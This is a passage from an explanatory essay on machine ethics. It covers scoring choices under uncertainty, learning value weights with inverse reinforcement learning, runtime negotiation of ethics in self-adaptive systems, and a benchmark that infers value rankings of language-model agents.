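In the first row, suppose the system ignores the book and the student fails. She could have passed if the system had recommended the book, and her chance of passing would have been better, so ignoring it is unacceptable from the point of view of that outcome. If the system recommends the book and she still fails, the choice is defensible because it gave her the better chance. Recommending is acceptable from the point of view of every outcome, so the program chooses it.

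The result changes if the designer forbids any misuse of personal data. Recommending the book always breaks this rule and ignoring it never does, so recommending scores 0. Ignoring is still open to criticism if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so it scores 0.3 and wins. (One passage in the paper gives the probability of this failure as 0.3, but the model and a later calculation make it 0.7.)

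We can apply the same method to Hal when he has no money and does not know whether Carla has any. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that she does, and he accepts the principles that fewer deaths are better and that nobody should cause a death. Leaving the insulin scores 0 because Hal dies, when taking it might have saved them both and offered better prospects under the first principle. Taking it scores 0.2 because it is acceptable if Carla can buy more but violates the second principle if she cannot.

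The program therefore outputs that Hal should take the insulin, and it would do so for any chance above zero. But the score falls as he becomes surer that Carla will die. This difference does not affect the result of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's test for an excusable choice.

Small changes in the numbers can also change the choice. The program accepts verbal estimates, such as "almost certainly not", which it treats as 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. If being found out counts as a loss of 3 for the library, recommending the book is better when the chance of discovery is below 8% and worse when it is above. "Almost certainly not" covers chances on both sides of 8%, so it isn't precise enough to determine the choice.

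Designers can avoid putting an exact number on a harm by declaring it immeasurably worse than another. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that the worse harm then takes priority however unlikely it is, which is the same problem the ant has with the party guest's threat.

Someone must also supply the program with the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Kolker and colleagues leave it to future work to generate these with a planning algorithm. They say that an earlier framework by Dennis and colleagues, for unforeseen circumstances in which no available outcome is good, did not deal with how likely the outcomes were.

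### Learning labels and weights

A program can also learn the labels and the priorities between values from data. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) divide this into two tasks in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The program first learns how far an action promotes each value, which they call grounding the values. It then learns how much weight a particular agent gives each value.

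They illustrate the model with a choice between two driving routes. Each route has a score for efficiency and one for sustainability, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | –1.8 | –2.0 | –5.6 |
| Motorway | –2.1 | –1.2 | –5.4 |

A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability will take the motorway, although it is less efficient. A driver who ranks efficiency strictly first will go through the city centre. The weights set how much of one value makes up for a loss in the other, but their effect depends on the units. Measuring efficiency on a different scale could make the same weights favour the other route.

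To ground a value, the program uses comparisons between pairs of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Each comparison includes a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly one trajectory is preferred to the other on that value. If A and B are the two trajectories' scores on the value, the number is:

y = eᴬ ÷ (eᴬ + eᴮ)

For the two routes, this gives the city centre about 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The program adjusts its estimated scores until they reproduce these numbers as closely as possible. The second task requires knowing how much better one trajectory is than the other, not only which is better.

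For the second task, the program tries a set of weights, works out how an agent with those weights would behave, and compares that with the real agent's behaviour. It adjusts the weights until the two agents perform each action in each state about equally often. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In the first, which has 1,200 states and seven actions, a firefighter has to balance professionalism against proximity, which here means saving as many people as possible even in dangerous conditions. The second is based on 714 segments of Shanghai's road network and involves the values of sustainability, comfort and efficiency. They used 10,000 comparisons for the first and 7,000 for the second.

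They then tested how often the learned model and the true one predicted the same preference between two randomly selected trajectories. Across 1,000 pairs, the predictions matched more than 99% of the time for the firefighters and at least 95% for the drivers. The learned weights were almost exactly right for the firefighters but less accurate for the drivers.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Agreement on pairs |
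|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row does not care about sustainability at all, but the program gives sustainability a weight of about 15%. This happens because faster roads in the simulation also tend to use less fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes. The mistake hardly affects route predictions on this map, but it matters more if the program has to explain the driver's choices, or if she moves to a city where the fastest roads use the most fuel.

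A program could make a more serious mistake of this kind in the insulin case. If it had never observed Hal with money while Carla had none, it could not tell whether he was selfish or merely self-interested, so it could not tell whether he would let her die to keep his money.

These tests were also easier than learning from people would be. The agents were simulated, and their choices followed the kind of weighted sum that the program was designed to find. The program learned the weights from each agent's complete policy instead of a limited sample of its behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the results apply to real-world data. They have tried a similar method on a real dataset, but only for single decisions.

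The method learns only part of the model, and the designer supplies the list of values and the features that describe each state. The program also assumes that everyone in a society means roughly the same thing by each value, so it could not represent Mary and Jane's disagreement about what happiness is.

As with an order inferred from court rulings, even a perfect learner would discover only the priorities people already have. Somebody would still have to decide whose behaviour is good enough to copy.

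### Several people with different priorities

Most agents affect more than one person, so a designer may have to combine several value systems. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a framework by Liscio and colleagues for identifying the values that matter in a situation, estimating each person's priorities and combining them. They also review ways to encode the result. Some systems choose the norms that best fit a ranked list of values, while others use rewards to train an agent to follow such a list. Osman and D'Inverno instead arrange values in a hierarchy, which lets a general value have different meanings in different contexts.

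Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, object that designers usually fix the ethical rules before anyone uses the system. They want systems to identify people's priorities and revise their behaviour while running, because those priorities differ and change. They adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, which covers requirements such as laws and safety rules, and soft ethics, which covers the choices those requirements leave open.

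Autili and colleagues give the example of a drone that monitors the environment. It has to obey aviation rules, but it can choose how to balance the quality of its data against the privacy of people nearby and the disturbance to wildlife. The right balance may depend on the season, the location and what the local community thinks. Autili and colleagues propose that the system reach agreements through negotiation, within the limits set by hard ethics.

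Instead of a value order, the designer would then specify a procedure for how the drone collects people's preferences, updates them, detects conflicts and stays within the law. This would let the drone respond to a complaint nobody had anticipated, provided it could represent what the complaint was about. If its model does not record noise, for example, residents who object to the noise cannot change its flight path.

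The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test a working system. It notes that existing methods of automated negotiation mostly deal with prices and resources, where each side's goals are clear. Ethical preferences may be vague, and people may disagree about whether the system has satisfied them.

Negotiation also raises the problem of who takes part. The birds cannot state their preferences as the residents can, so somebody has to decide who speaks for them and how much weight that person's view gets. A powerful group could use negotiation to get its way, much as the strong agents in the ant society could demand food from the weak.

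### Values inferred from language-model agents

Agents based on large language models can act without an explicit value order, but researchers can still infer an order from their behaviour. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict. For each task, psychologists checked two reference solutions, one favouring each value. A language model then scored the agent's behaviour against a list of observable signs of each value. Dong and colleagues used these scores to estimate how each agent ranked the values.

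The agents' rankings were similar. On one list of moral values, 11 of the 14 ranked either care or loyalty first. On a list of everyday values, all 14 ranked privacy in the bottom two. This agreement doesn't make the rankings right, and a user who cares a lot about privacy might want it ranked higher.

The project also shows how much software can contribute to constructing the states. An automated pipeline worked out which objects and attributes each test environment should contain, then wrote a program to simulate it. One software agent tested the program and another repaired it. The pipeline produced 450 candidate environments. Psychologists checked each one for realism, consistency and faithfulness to the task it came from, and the final set contained 394.

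The 12% reduction includes duplicates, and the final set includes environments that needed repairs, so 12% is not the share of environments that were wrong. The result shows that a program can draft many small worlds with a person checking each one. But these are artificial test environments, where the program defines what exists, whereas a robot in a stranger's house needs a model that matches what is there.

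An inferred ranking may also change when the language model stays the same. Dong and colleagues ran the models in four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. They found that changing the harness altered the agents' values, and that steering the agents with added "skills" had a stronger effect. Anyone who measures an agent's priorities in one harness would therefore have to measure them again before relying on them in another.
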